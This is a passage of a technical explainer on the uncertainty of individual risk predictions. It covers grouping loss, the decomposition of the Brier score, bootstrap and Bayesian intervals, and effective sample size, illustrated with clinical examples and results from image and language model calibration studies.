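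*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that providers of high-risk systems in the European Union could use disagreement between models to report how well a system works for a particular person. It notes that calibrated models can also disagree, and that researchers haven't settled how this disagreement relates to other estimates of uncertainty. For now, the most direct check is to fit several models to the same inputs, confirm that they perform about equally well, and compare their probabilities for the case in question.

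### Missing inputs that the software filled in

Patient A is average on all three features, including the laboratory value. If a laboratory measured that value, the prediction of 4% stands. If it was missing and the software filled in the average, the prediction and the chart are the same, but the real value could easily lie anywhere from 2 standard deviations below the mean to 2 above, which would put the risk between 1.5% and 10%. The average risk over all possible values is also slightly higher, at about 4.5%, because high values raise the risk more than low values reduce it.

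Missing measurements are common in practice. In Pate and colleagues' data, fewer than 40% of patients had a recorded cholesterol ratio. When scoring patients, models A to E replaced missing measurements with the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, as the QRISK calculator does. Model F drew plausible values at random, guided by the patient's other data. Of the men to whom model A gave a risk between 7% and 8%, 4% reached the treatment threshold under model E and 9% under model F. Of those between 9% and 10%, 29% reached it under each model.

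Model F shows how much variation the averages can hide. It doesn't show what the right score would have been, because a random draw isn't the patient's real measurement. Pate and colleagues called this uncertainty avoidable, since a clinic can measure the missing values. A doctor can ask for those measurements only if the chart marks which values came from the software.

### Whether a patient has a true risk

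If model A gives a woman a risk of 9.5% and model F gives her 5%, neither number is necessarily her real risk. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) points out that valid methods can give the same person very different risks. One explanation is statistical variation. Another is that people don't have a single true risk. The paper also shows that a population's risk can be divided among its members in more than one way. If 4 of 100 people develop a disease, for example, everyone may have had a 4% risk, or 4 people may have been certain to develop it and the other 96 certain not to.

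*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers two ways to define individual risk. The more familiar one takes the frequency in a group and applies it to a member of that group. But everyone belongs to many groups. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), which draws on Dawid's work, describes the case where two groups overlap and neither contains the other. For example, a patient may be a 71-year-old smoker with a clean scan, where the cancer rate is 6% among 71-year-old smokers and 2% among patients with clean scans. If very few past patients belong to both groups, there is no general rule for choosing which rate to use.

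The other approach starts from individual risks and works out what they imply for group frequencies. Dawid found that this gives essentially unique values for those risks, but only relative to a given body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. He concluded that individual risk remains a deeply problematic idea, though people can still use it in practice if they know the pitfalls.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises the related objection that even calibration within a chosen group doesn't settle what a score means as evidence about one member of that group.

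True risk, as used so far, is a more modest idea because it depends on which features the model receives. It is still an idealisation, because a patient with a detailed record may be the only person who will ever have exactly those feature values. The frequency among such cases then refers to an imagined larger population.

Most of the five differences can be explained by treating a probability as a frequency within a group. A rate based on 50 cases is less precise than one based on 10,000, and smokers and non-smokers with the same score may have different rates. If two models use the same features and give a patient 4% and 12%, at least one of the estimates is wrong. If they use different features, both estimates can be correct because they describe different groups of patients. This is another reason not to treat all the disagreement between models A and F as error.

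The objection does rule out an interval meant to contain a patient's own chance of disease regardless of what anyone knows about her. Anyone who reports an interval should state which population and features it refers to, such as women in England with the same values for the 14 QRISK2 inputs.

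## Testing whether cases with the same score share the same risk

A calibrated model can be wrong about every patient, as with the 1,000 patients who all score 4% although half have a true risk of 1% and half 7%. If the hospital treats patients whose risk is 5% or higher, it treats none of these patients, including the 500 whose true risk is 7%. Attribution charts don't show this error, because each patient's bars correctly account for the score of 4%.

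High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that cases with the same score share the same risk. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) construct a calibrated classifier whose scores always fall on the same side of the decision threshold as the true risks. This classifier is as accurate as any could be on that task, but none of its scores equals the true risk.

### The three parts of the Brier score

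Let S be a case's score, C the fraction of cases with that score that have the outcome, and Q the case's true risk. Let Y be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, a common measure of how good probabilities are, is the average of (S − Y)². The error splits into three steps:

S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y)

Squaring this gives three squares and some cross products, and the cross products average to zero. Among cases with the same features, Y averages to Q while S, C and Q stay constant, so every product that contains Q − Y averages out. Among cases with the same score, Q averages to C while S and C stay constant, so the product of S − C and C − Q averages out too. The average of (Q − Y)² at a given true risk is Q(1 − Q), the variance of a yes/no outcome. With E for the average over all cases, this leaves

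E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The first term is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the aleatoric part. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) gives a short proof and some history. Murphy and Winkler had observed by 1977 that removing the calibration loss doesn't remove the grouping loss, which Kull and Flach later named.

For the 1,000 patients, the terms are these:

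| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | (0.04 − 0.04)² | 0 |
| Grouping loss | ½ × (0.04 − 0.01)² + ½ × (0.04 − 0.07)² | 0.0009 |
| Aleatoric part | ½ × 0.01 × 0.99 + ½ × 0.07 × 0.93 | 0.0375 |
| Brier score | | 0.0384 |

The grouping loss is only about 2% of the total, but its square root is 3 percentage points, which is a large error for a score of 4%. The Brier score alone can't reveal this error, because it would still be 0.0384 if all 1,000 patients had a risk of 4%, and all of it would then be aleatoric.

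Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, show that the same three-way split holds for every proper loss, meaning every scoring rule under which reporting the true risk gives the best expected result. They describe the middle term, the grouping loss, as the information the model loses when it compresses all of a patient's features into one score. It is zero only if the score alone is enough to work out the true risk. In their example, half the cases have a true risk of 90% and half 10%, and the model gives everyone 50%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but grouping loss accounts for 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25.

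Some studies add the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every term, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those above.

### Estimating the grouping loss

Nobody can observe Q for a single patient, but outcome rates in groups of patients are observable. The method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues uses them as follows:

1. Take labelled cases that the model did not see in training, and sort them into bins by score.
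2. Divide the cases into two halves. In each bin, use the first half to fit a decision tree that predicts the outcome from the features. The tree's branches divide the bin into regions.
3. In the second half, compute the outcome rate in each region. Average the squared differences between these rates and the rate in the whole bin, giving larger regions more weight.
4. Subtract the amount that sampling noise would produce.
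5. Subtract the amount that comes from putting slightly different scores in the same bin.
6. Average the results over the bins, giving larger bins more weight.

If a bin has n cases and an outcome rate of c, and region j has n(j) cases and a rate of m(j), the third step gives

the sum, over all regions, of (n(j)/n) × [m(j) − c]²

and the fourth step subtracts

the sum, over all regions, of (n(j)/n) × m(j)[1 − m(j)]/[n(j) − 1], minus c(1 − c)/(n − 1)

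Suppose that the second half contains 1,000 patients with a score of 4%, and that the tree splits them into 500 smokers, 35 of whom had cancer, and 500 non-smokers, 5 of whom did. The third step gives 0.0009 and the fourth subtracts about 0.00004, so the estimate is about 0.00086. The correction matters much more when regions are small. If everyone had a true risk of 4% and the tree split the 1,000 patients into 100 regions of 10, the third step would give about 0.0038 on average from chance alone, about four times the real grouping loss in the smoking example.

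The fifth step prevents a different false alarm. A model might correctly give half the patients a 1% risk and the other half a 7% risk. If the analyst puts them all in one bin from 0% to 10%, the third step gives 0.0009 even though the model has no grouping loss. The fifth step fits a smooth calibration curve and subtracts how much the curve varies within the bin.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width and fitted the trees with an average of at least 30 cases per region. These settings suit image classifiers better than rare diseases. The lowest of 15 equal bins runs from 0% to 6.7%, which could include most of a screening population, so bins with equal numbers of patients would work better. Regions also need to be larger, because 30 patients with a 4% risk would have 1.2 cancers on average, with a 29% chance of none.

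The result is only a lower bound, because the method compares averages between regions and misses differences within them. Suppose that 80% of the smokers and 20% of the non-smokers have the 7% risk, and the rest have 1%. The rates are then 5.8% for smokers and 2.2% for non-smokers, and a split by smoking measures only 0.0003 of the true grouping loss of 0.0009. A better split would measure more, but apart from errors in the estimate itself, no split can exceed the true loss. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but the grouping loss may still be high when the estimate is low.

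### What the test can miss

The test can miss a small group whose risk is very different. If 10 of the 1,000 patients have a true risk of 20%, perhaps 2 of them will have cancer. An exact 95% interval for 2 out of 10 is about 3% to 56%, which includes the model's 4%. The group also adds less than 0.0003 to the grouping loss. Patients like B, who have an extreme laboratory value, are too rare for this test to show whether their risk differs from the model's estimate.

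The tree may also split on the wrong features. Suppose that smokers under 60 and non-smokers over 60 have a true risk of 7%, that everyone else has 1%, and that the four groups are equally large. Splitting by smoking or age alone gives 4% on both sides. Only splitting on both reveals the difference, so when the tree is built one feature at a time, neither looks useful as the first split.

Analysts can also test whether the model's errors follow a pattern in the features without dividing cases into bins. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) develops such a test for language models. It treats answers to the same prompt as related because they often share a mistake. The analyst still has to choose how to measure similarity between cases, and that choice determines which errors the test can find.

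Differences that come from unmeasured features also stay hidden, as noted earlier. If only an unrecorded blood test separates the 1% and 7% patients, everyone's true risk given the recorded features is 4%, and the grouping loss is zero by definition. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado cover this case by splitting the third term again. With R for the risk given everything relevant, recorded or not,

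E[Q(1 − Q)] = E(Q − R)² + E[R(1 − R)]

In the example, the 0.0009 moves from the grouping loss into the first term on the right, but the 500 high-risk patients still go untreated. A hospital that finds no grouping loss has therefore learned something about how the model uses its inputs, but not whether the hospital records the right ones.

### Grouping loss in image and language models

Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) examined image classifiers that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The score was the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and the outcome was whether that answer was right. The main test used 30,000 pictures of the same kinds of objects, depicted in other forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. The table shows three of the classifiers before and after recalibration by isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve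 that maps scores to outcome rates.

| Network | Calibration loss: before | After | Grouping loss (lower bound): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| ViT B-16 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.039 |

Before recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny looks much better calibrated than Inception. Afterwards, both have almost no calibration loss, but ConvNeXt Tiny has about four times as much detectable grouping loss, which the calibration figures don't measure.

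On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same method found almost no difference in risk among cases with the same score (0.002 for ConvNeXt Tiny). The estimate for a text classifier also rose, from 0.000 on topics from its training to 0.015 on new ones. A result near zero on the developer's data may therefore not hold at a hospital with different patients, so the hospital should repeat the test on its own records.

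These networks are now old, but later studies have found the same problem in language models. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked three families of open models for birth dates, company founders and composers of music, with about 10,000 questions of each kind. They measured the confidence of one model, Mistral-7B, by how consistently it answered the same question. On birth dates, this confidence looked well calibrated overall, but it was fairly accurate for American and French people and very inaccurate for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

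Cases can be grouped by how a model reached its answer as well as by the topic of the question. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a predictor of whether answers from the model Qwen3-8B were correct. They had already calibrated the predictor separately for each topic. Among computer-security answers that it scored at 70% to 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. But of the answers whose written reasoning considered several plausible options, 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although the two groups had almost the same average score.

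Many language models are also poorly calibrated, which is a more basic problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Opposite errors like these could partly cancel in a calibration check that mixes easy and hard tasks, though the paper doesn't measure grouping loss.

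### When grouping loss changes a decision

Grouping loss does no harm to a decision if everyone with the same score should get the same treatment anyway. Suppose half the patients with a given score have a true risk of 1% and the other half have a true risk of 7%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, none of them are treated, and a doctor who knew their true risks would make the same decision. If the threshold is 5%, that doctor would treat the half with a 7% risk.

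The harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of 5% makes sense if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so a needless treatment can count as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 19. Treating the 500 patients with a 7% risk would catch 35 cancers, preventing 665 units of harm, but would also mean 465 needless treatments. The hospital loses a net benefit of 200 units by treating nobody. Treating all 1,000 would be worse than treating nobody, because it would prevent 760 units of harm but cause 960.

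An analyst with only an estimate of the grouping loss doesn't know exactly how the true risks are distributed. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derived bounds on the expected loss for this situation. Let t be the threshold, c the outcome rate at the score, G the grouping loss at that score, and K the cost of a missed case plus the cost of a needless treatment. The expected loss per patient, compared with decisions based on the true risks, is at least

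K × (G − V), or zero if V is larger than G

where V is c(t − c) if c is below the threshold and (1 − c)(c − t) otherwise. V is the largest spread of true risks that need not change any decision. The loss is at most

(K/2) × [√(G + (c − t)²) − |c − t|]

The table gives these bounds for the 1,000 patients. The two costs always add up to 20, so a higher threshold means a higher cost for needless treatment.

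| Threshold | Lower bound | Actual loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 200 | 216 |
| 4% | 18 | 300 | 300 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 216 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 71 |

The loss is greatest when the threshold equals the score. At a threshold of 3%, the hospital makes the opposite mistake by treating everyone, including the 500 patients with a 1% risk. The bounds can be far apart, as they are here, because the same grouping loss can come from many mixtures of risks. They also assume that G is the true grouping loss, so if an analyst's estimate of G is too low, the upper bound may be too low as well.

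Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether such estimates predict which models are worth improving, using six pre-trained language models, 14 hate-speech detection datasets and 11 decision thresholds. The estimated grouping loss explained about half of the variation in how much four more elaborate methods gained over simple recalibration (r² of about 0.5), while the Brier score and the usual measures of calibration error explained at most a tenth. A developer deciding whether to retrain a model would therefore learn more from the grouping loss near the threshold than from an overall performance figure.

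### How to reduce grouping loss

Ordinary recalibration can't reduce grouping loss, because it gives all cases with the same score the same new score. It can even increase the loss by merging different scores. In an example from Dey and colleagues, a language model is 90% confident in every answer but gets 80% right, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 80% reduces the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, and removing it requires information about the question.

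**Recalibrating within subgroups** uses that kind of information. In the smoking example, among people who scored 4%, smokers would move to 7% and non-smokers to 1%. SHAP values for the original model still explain the original 4% score, so the developer should compute new ones for the corrected model, with smoking among its inputs.

Chen and colleagues used a decision tree to find eight subgroups of questions and recalibrated each one separately. For Mistral-7B's answers about composers, ordinary recalibration reduced the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.203, but the estimated grouping loss rose slightly, from 0.010 to 0.011. Subgroup recalibration reduced the Brier score to 0.190 and the estimated grouping loss to 0.000. It also gave a better Brier score than ordinary recalibration in all 17 combinations of model, confidence method and type of question in their main comparison. But the calibration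 loss was higher in 13 of them, probably because each subgroup's correction was fitted to fewer cases. Subgroup recalibration also had no advantage on open-ended questions.

**Multicalibration** requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. A 71-year-old smoker, for example, can belong to both a group of smokers and a group of people over 70. The basic algorithm that Fedorova and colleagues describe finds the combination of group and score where a correction would reduce the Brier score most. It replaces that score with the group's observed outcome rate, then repeats until the remaining errors are small enough. For the 1,000 patients, correcting the smokers' scores and then the non-smokers' would reduce the Brier score by 0.00045 each time, removing the whole grouping loss of 0.0009.

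Adding groups based on the model's reasoning to those based on topic reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. Extra groups help only if they reveal errors that the existing groups hide. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because the permitted error is inversely proportional to a group's share of the cases. A group with 1% of the cases is allowed ten times the error of a group with 10%.

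A richer model can separate patients to whom the current one gives the same score. In the hate-speech experiments, retraining the language model's last layer improved decisions more than recalibration did, and so did training a second model on the inputs and the first model's output. One version of the second-model approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Subgroup recalibration took much less computing time but improved decisions less.

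More detail can also make a model worse. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, show this with a small example in which a decision tree learns from only a few cases. Their Brier score counts both outcomes:

| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.38 |
| Splits until each group has only one outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

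One split removes most of the grouping loss. Further splits leave so few cases in each group that the estimated risks become much less accurate. The grouping loss also rises again, because the tree then predicts only 0% or 100% and so gives cases with different risks the same score.

Anyone who changes a model to reduce grouping loss should compare the old and new versions on cases that neither was fitted to. The comparison should include the decisions each version leads to, since Dey and colleagues found that a better Brier score doesn't always lead to better choices about which answers to send for review.

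## Estimating the uncertainty of a single prediction

Tests for grouping loss compare outcome rates between groups, so they don't work for patient B, who has too few counterparts to form a group. A developer can still ask how much B's predicted risk of 4% might have changed if the hospital had trained the model on a different sample of patients. Several methods address this question or a related one, but not all of them can distinguish B from A.

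| Method | What it uses | Can A and B get different results? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance formula | Sampling error in the coefficients | Yes |
| Bootstrap | Repeated fits to resampled or simulated data | Yes |
| Bayesian posterior | All plausible parameter values, weighted by how plausible they are | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | Neural networks trained from different random starts | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with random units switched off | Yes, but the difference may be too small |
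| Venn-Abers interval | Calibration cases with similar scores | No |
| Conformal prediction set | The model's errors on calibration cases | Not in the usual form |

### The covariance formula

Software that fits a logistic regression can report how uncertain each coefficient is and how the errors in different coefficients are related. Together these numbers form the covariance matrix V. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, show how to turn it into an interval for one person's risk. If x lists the patient's feature values, with a 1 in front for the intercept, the variance of the predicted log-odds is

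the sum, over all pairs j and k, of x(j) × x(k) × V(j,k)

The square root of this variance is the standard error. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the predicted log-odds, and the last step is to convert both ends to probabilities.

Patient A is average on every feature, so only the error in the intercept matters. Suppose the intercept's standard error is 0.10. Patient B is far from the average, and B's distance from it on each feature multiplies the error in that feature's coefficient. If each of those coefficients has a standard error of 0.18 and the errors are unrelated, B's variance is 0.10² + (4² + 1.5² + 1²) × 0.18², and the standard error is about 0.80.

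| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 4% | 4% |
| Standard error (log-odds) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 95% interval (log-odds) | −3.37 to −2.98 | −4.75 to −1.61 |
| 95% interval (risk) | 3.3% to 4.8% | 0.9% to 16.7% |

The model estimates A's risk to within about a percentage point, while B's could plausibly be below 1% or above 16%. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest also calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of a treatment threshold. About 1% of A's distribution is above a 5% threshold, compared with 39% of B's.

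In their paper on sample size, Riley and colleagues applied the covariance formula to a published model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes. The model uses three warning signs: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. With 453 patients, the minimum under the usual criteria, the average interval would be 8 percentage points wide, but patients with all three signs would have an estimated risk of 49% with an interval from 28% to 70%. Riley and colleagues describe this group as having only two of the signs, but the model's equation gives 49% only for all three. To narrow every interval to 10 points, the developers would need 9,126 patients. Riley and colleagues note that intervals can vary considerably among people with the same estimated risk.

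### Effective sample size

A standard error in log-odds means little to most doctors. *Effective sample size* (2023) translates it into a number of patients. If N independent patients each have a risk of p, the variance of their outcome rate is p(1−p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction and solving for N gives

N = p(1−p) / (variance of the predicted risk)

This variance has to be on the probability scale. Multiplying the standard error in log-odds by p(1−p), the slope of the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities, gives approximately the right value. The slope at 4% is 0.0384, so the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points for A and 3.1 for B:

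A: N = 0.0384 / 0.00384² ≈ 2,600

B: N = 0.0384 / 0.0307² ≈ 41

B's prediction is about as precise as a cancer rate estimated from 41 similar patients, one or two of whom would have had cancer.

The paper illustrates the idea with 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom 28 were in shock when they reached hospital. A logistic model that used age and shock to predict death within 30 days gave the 28 patients in shock effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. Telling one of them that the prediction comes from a study of 1,214 people would be true but misleading.

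The effective sample size can be larger than the number of real patients with the same signs. In the foot ulcer model, the formula gives about 32 for people whose only warning sign is a previous ulcer or amputation, but a sample of 453 would contain only about 9 such people. The rest of the precision comes from patients with other combinations of signs, and it is justified only if the effects of the signs add up as the model assumes.

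### Averaging can change the estimate

Uncertainty about B's risk also affects the best single estimate of it. An error of 0.8 in the log-odds is equally likely in either direction, but adding 0.8 raises the risk from 4% to 8.5%, while subtracting 0.8 lowers it only to 1.8%. The average over B's distribution is therefore about 5.2%, although the median is still 4%. A's average stays at 4.0%. The two predictions were equal only because they were calculated without the uncertainty in the model's coefficients.

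If the hospital treats patients whose risk is 5% or higher, B would qualify for treatment based on the average, but A would not. As with recalibration, a developer who reports the new figure should also recompute the SHAP values.

The estimate can also move the other way. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, which suggests a biopsy. A bootstrap, which refits the model many times, gives a distribution with a mean of 4.7% and a median of 4.3%, which suggests no biopsy. As with patient B, the mean is higher than the median, but here both are below the equation's estimate.

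Riley and colleagues consider the mean of the distribution more accurate. The argument for this is good when the distribution is a Bayesian posterior, which describes how plausible each risk is given the data. It is weaker for a bootstrap distribution, because statisticians often take the gap between the bootstrap mean and the original estimate as a sign of bias in the fitting method. Correcting for that bias would move the estimate from 5.1% to 5.5%. For a patient this close to the threshold, it is safer to conclude that the model can't settle the decision than to rely on either number.

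### Refitting the model with the bootstrap

The covariance formula works for standard regression models. The bootstrap works for almost any model:

1. Draw patients at random from the training data, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original.
2. Repeat the whole model-building process on the new data, including any selection of features.
3. Use the new model to predict the patient's risk.
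4. Repeat this at least 200 times, and preferably 1,000 or more for an interval. The middle 95% of the predictions form the interval.

Riley and colleagues used this method in a comparison similar to the earlier example of two hospitals with 500 and 40,000 patients. They fitted the same kind of logistic model to 40,830 heart attack patients and to a random 500 of them, 35 of whom had died within 30 days. They refitted each model 10,000 times and compared the predictions for the same five people. The model fitted to 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%, which corresponds to an effective sample size of roughly 11 patients.

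A hospital that uses someone else's model usually can't estimate the uncertainty of a single prediction, because it doesn't have the training data. The developer would have to supply the refitted models or, for a regression, the covariance matrix. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes saving a minimal version of each refitted model and distributing these versions with the main model.

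They also compared two kinds of bootstrap. The non-parametric version draws patients with replacement, as in the steps above. The parametric version keeps every patient's features but generates new outcomes from the fitted model, so a patient with a predicted risk of 4% dies in about 4% of the simulated datasets. They tested both on simulated outcomes for 2,812 patients, for which they could work out the correct effective sample sizes.

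The non-parametric bootstrap was accurate for logistic regression and close for elastic net, a regression that shrinks its coefficients. Its values were somewhat too high for XGBoost, much too high for the random forest and too low for the neural network. The parametric bootstrap was more accurate for all five models, but the test suited it because the simulated outcomes came from the same type of model that the bootstrap assumed. Thomassen and colleagues say other settings still need testing.

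They then used the parametric bootstrap on models trained on 23,034 heart attack patients in the United States. On 17,796 patients from other countries, the models were about equally good at ranking patients by risk, with c-statistics (the version of Harrell's C for yes/no outcomes) of 0.82 to 0.83. Their effective sample sizes were very different:

| Model | Median effective sample size | Range |
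|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12–63,125 |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59–6,299 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3–2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2–942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1–1,643 |

Even with 23,034 patients, the logistic model's prediction for one person was only as precise as a death rate estimated from 12 similar people. The models also often gave the same patient quite different risks, and the c-statistic doesn't reflect either problem.

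The random forest's effective sample size could be much higher for new patients than the median of 4 suggests. At a risk of 4%, a value of 4 would mean a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a c-statistic of 0.82 on new patients. A likely reason for the low value is that Thomassen and colleagues calculated it for patients in the training data. A random forest's prediction for someone it was trained on can depend heavily on that person's own outcome, which changes at random in each simulated dataset. The result is a reason to check a random forest's stability on new cases, but it doesn't prove that the forest bases each prediction on four patients.

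### Intervals based on the score alone

Some methods estimate uncertainty from the trained model's scores and a separate set of labelled cases. They are convenient for outside users, but they give the same uncertainty estimate to all patients with the same score.

The simplest method is a confidence interval around a calibration curve, which shows the observed outcome rate at each predicted risk. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. For women with a predicted risk of 80%, the interval for the actual rate is 78% to 100%. At a predicted risk of 20%, it is about 25% to 45%, which excludes the prediction. This is evidence that the model may be badly calibrated in the new population. But the interval describes the average risk of everyone with the same predicted risk, so A and B would get the same interval.

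*Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd, 2023) applies a related method, **Venn-Abers intervals**, to machine failures. The method fits two rising calibration curves to the same labelled cases, adding the new case to the first as if the outcome had not happened and to the second as if it had. The interval runs between the two curves' values at the new case's score. One of these values is guaranteed to be calibrated if the new case comes from the same population as the others. In one example, a random forest gave a machine a 46% probability of failure, and the Venn-Abers interval was 41% to 70%. Another machine had a score of 92% and an interval of 97% to 100%.

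The width of a Venn-Abers interval depends on how many calibration cases have similar scores. Suppose 200 patients share the step of the curve around 4%, and 8 of them had cancer. Adding a patient without cancer gives 8/201, or 4.0%, and adding one with cancer gives 9/201, or 4.5%, so the interval is 4.0% to 4.5%. A 95% confidence interval for a rate of 8 in 200 is much wider, at about 2% to 8%. So a narrow Venn-Abers interval doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk lies inside it, even for the group. The calculation uses only the score, so A and B get the same interval whatever the training data contained.

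**Conformal prediction** gives a guarantee about outcomes rather than probabilities. For a yes/no question, it returns a set containing "yes", "no", both, or occasionally neither. The developer first measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the actual outcomes in a calibration set. The method then includes every answer that would not fit unusually badly compared with those cases. With a target of 95%, the set contains the correct answer for at least 95% of new cases on average, if they come from the same population as the calibration set.

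This set contains possible outcomes, not a range of probabilities. In the population used earlier to compare the two scales, "cancer" would enter the set only at a predicted risk of about 22% or higher. A and B would therefore both get the set "no cancer", whether B's true risk was 1% or 16%. A patient whose risk is known to be almost exactly 50% would get a set containing both outcomes, even though there is almost no epistemic uncertainty. Researchers have developed many variations, but a guarantee about the outcome doesn't by itself show how precise the risk estimate is. Thomassen and colleagues also point out that conformal intervals can't be converted directly into an effective sample size.

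### Bayesian models, ensembles and dropout

A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different parameter values are before the data are used, and updates it with the training cases. The resulting posterior distribution directly gives a distribution for each patient's risk. Riley and colleagues describe a study in which Fanconi and colleagues used Bayesian logistic regression to predict emergency care after chemotherapy. Fanconi's group identified patients whose interval included the 20% decision threshold as needing more information. Predictions were also more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

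For a simple model with plenty of data, the posterior and the bootstrap usually give similar answers. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, show this in a simulated logistic regression, where 100 draws from the posterior and 100 bootstrap fits produce very similar curves. They also link the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in machine learning to the variance of the prediction. This measure, the mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing the correct parameters would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. For a yes/no outcome and a large sample, it is approximately

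(variance of the predicted risk) / (2p(1−p))

This equals 1/(2N), where N is the effective sample size, so the two measures contain the same information. It is about 0.0002 for A and about 0.012 for B, but B's effective sample size of 41 patients is much easier to explain.

Exact Bayesian calculations are usually too slow for large neural networks, so a common shortcut is to replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), these approximations tend to concentrate around one solution and miss the uncertainty from other, quite different networks that also fit the data.

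**Deep ensembles** train the same network several times on the same data, changing only random choices such as the starting weights. The average of the networks' outputs is the prediction, and their spread shows how much the prediction depends on those choices. The spread leaves out the uncertainty from having one sample of patients instead of another. For the logistic model of A and B, every run would arrive at the same coefficients, so an ensemble would give B a spread of zero. Jain and Bates report that random training effects accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty in their experiments with neural networks, which would explain why ensembles often work well for such networks.

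**Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one trained network. It repeats the prediction with different randomly chosen units switched off, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate. The method is fast, but Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* that the spread can fail to grow where training data are missing. They trained models on 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve, leaving out the middle section. A Gaussian process (a Bayesian model for curves) and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's uncertainty stayed about the same everywhere.

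A test with two input features gave a similar result. The dropout network made large errors in the region without data, but its estimated uncertainty was the same there as elsewhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts helped but lost the advantage of training only one network. These were small artificial problems, and the researchers say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method. But patient B's laboratory value is far from almost all the training data, so a developer shouldn't rely on dropout for such a patient without testing it.

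### Testing the estimates

A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high where the predicted probabilities are far from the true ones. Ordinary datasets record one outcome per case, which isn't enough to check this. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used images that many people had labelled. One collection had about 50 labels per image, and the share of people who chose each label served as the true probability. The researchers could then measure the regret for each image, which is the extra error from using the model's prediction instead of the best possible one. With the Brier score, the regret for a yes/no outcome is the squared difference between the predicted and true risk. If B's predicted risk was 4% and the true risk was 10%, the regret would be (0.04 − 0.10)², or 0.0036.

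One study compared fourteen methods for neural networks, including ensembles and dropout. Researchers often judge such methods by how well they detect images unlike the training data. On the collection with 50 labels, the methods' ranking on detection was almost unrelated to their ranking on regret. The correlation was 0.18 for moderately unusual images and 0.04 for very unusual ones, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation with active learning, which uses uncertainty to choose what to label next, was also only 0.18. A developer who picks a method because it detects unusual patients well can't assume that it also shows whose risk estimates are wrong.

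A third task, ranking predictions by total expected error, agreed almost perfectly with regret (0.96), mainly because images with high total error also had high regret. The data could therefore hardly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. On two other datasets where these did differ, methods that used separate estimates of both did only slightly better than either estimate alone, and all were far from the best possible result. Some of these problems may be specific to images, but a hospital has even less data to test with because it sees only one outcome per patient.

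### What the intervals leave out

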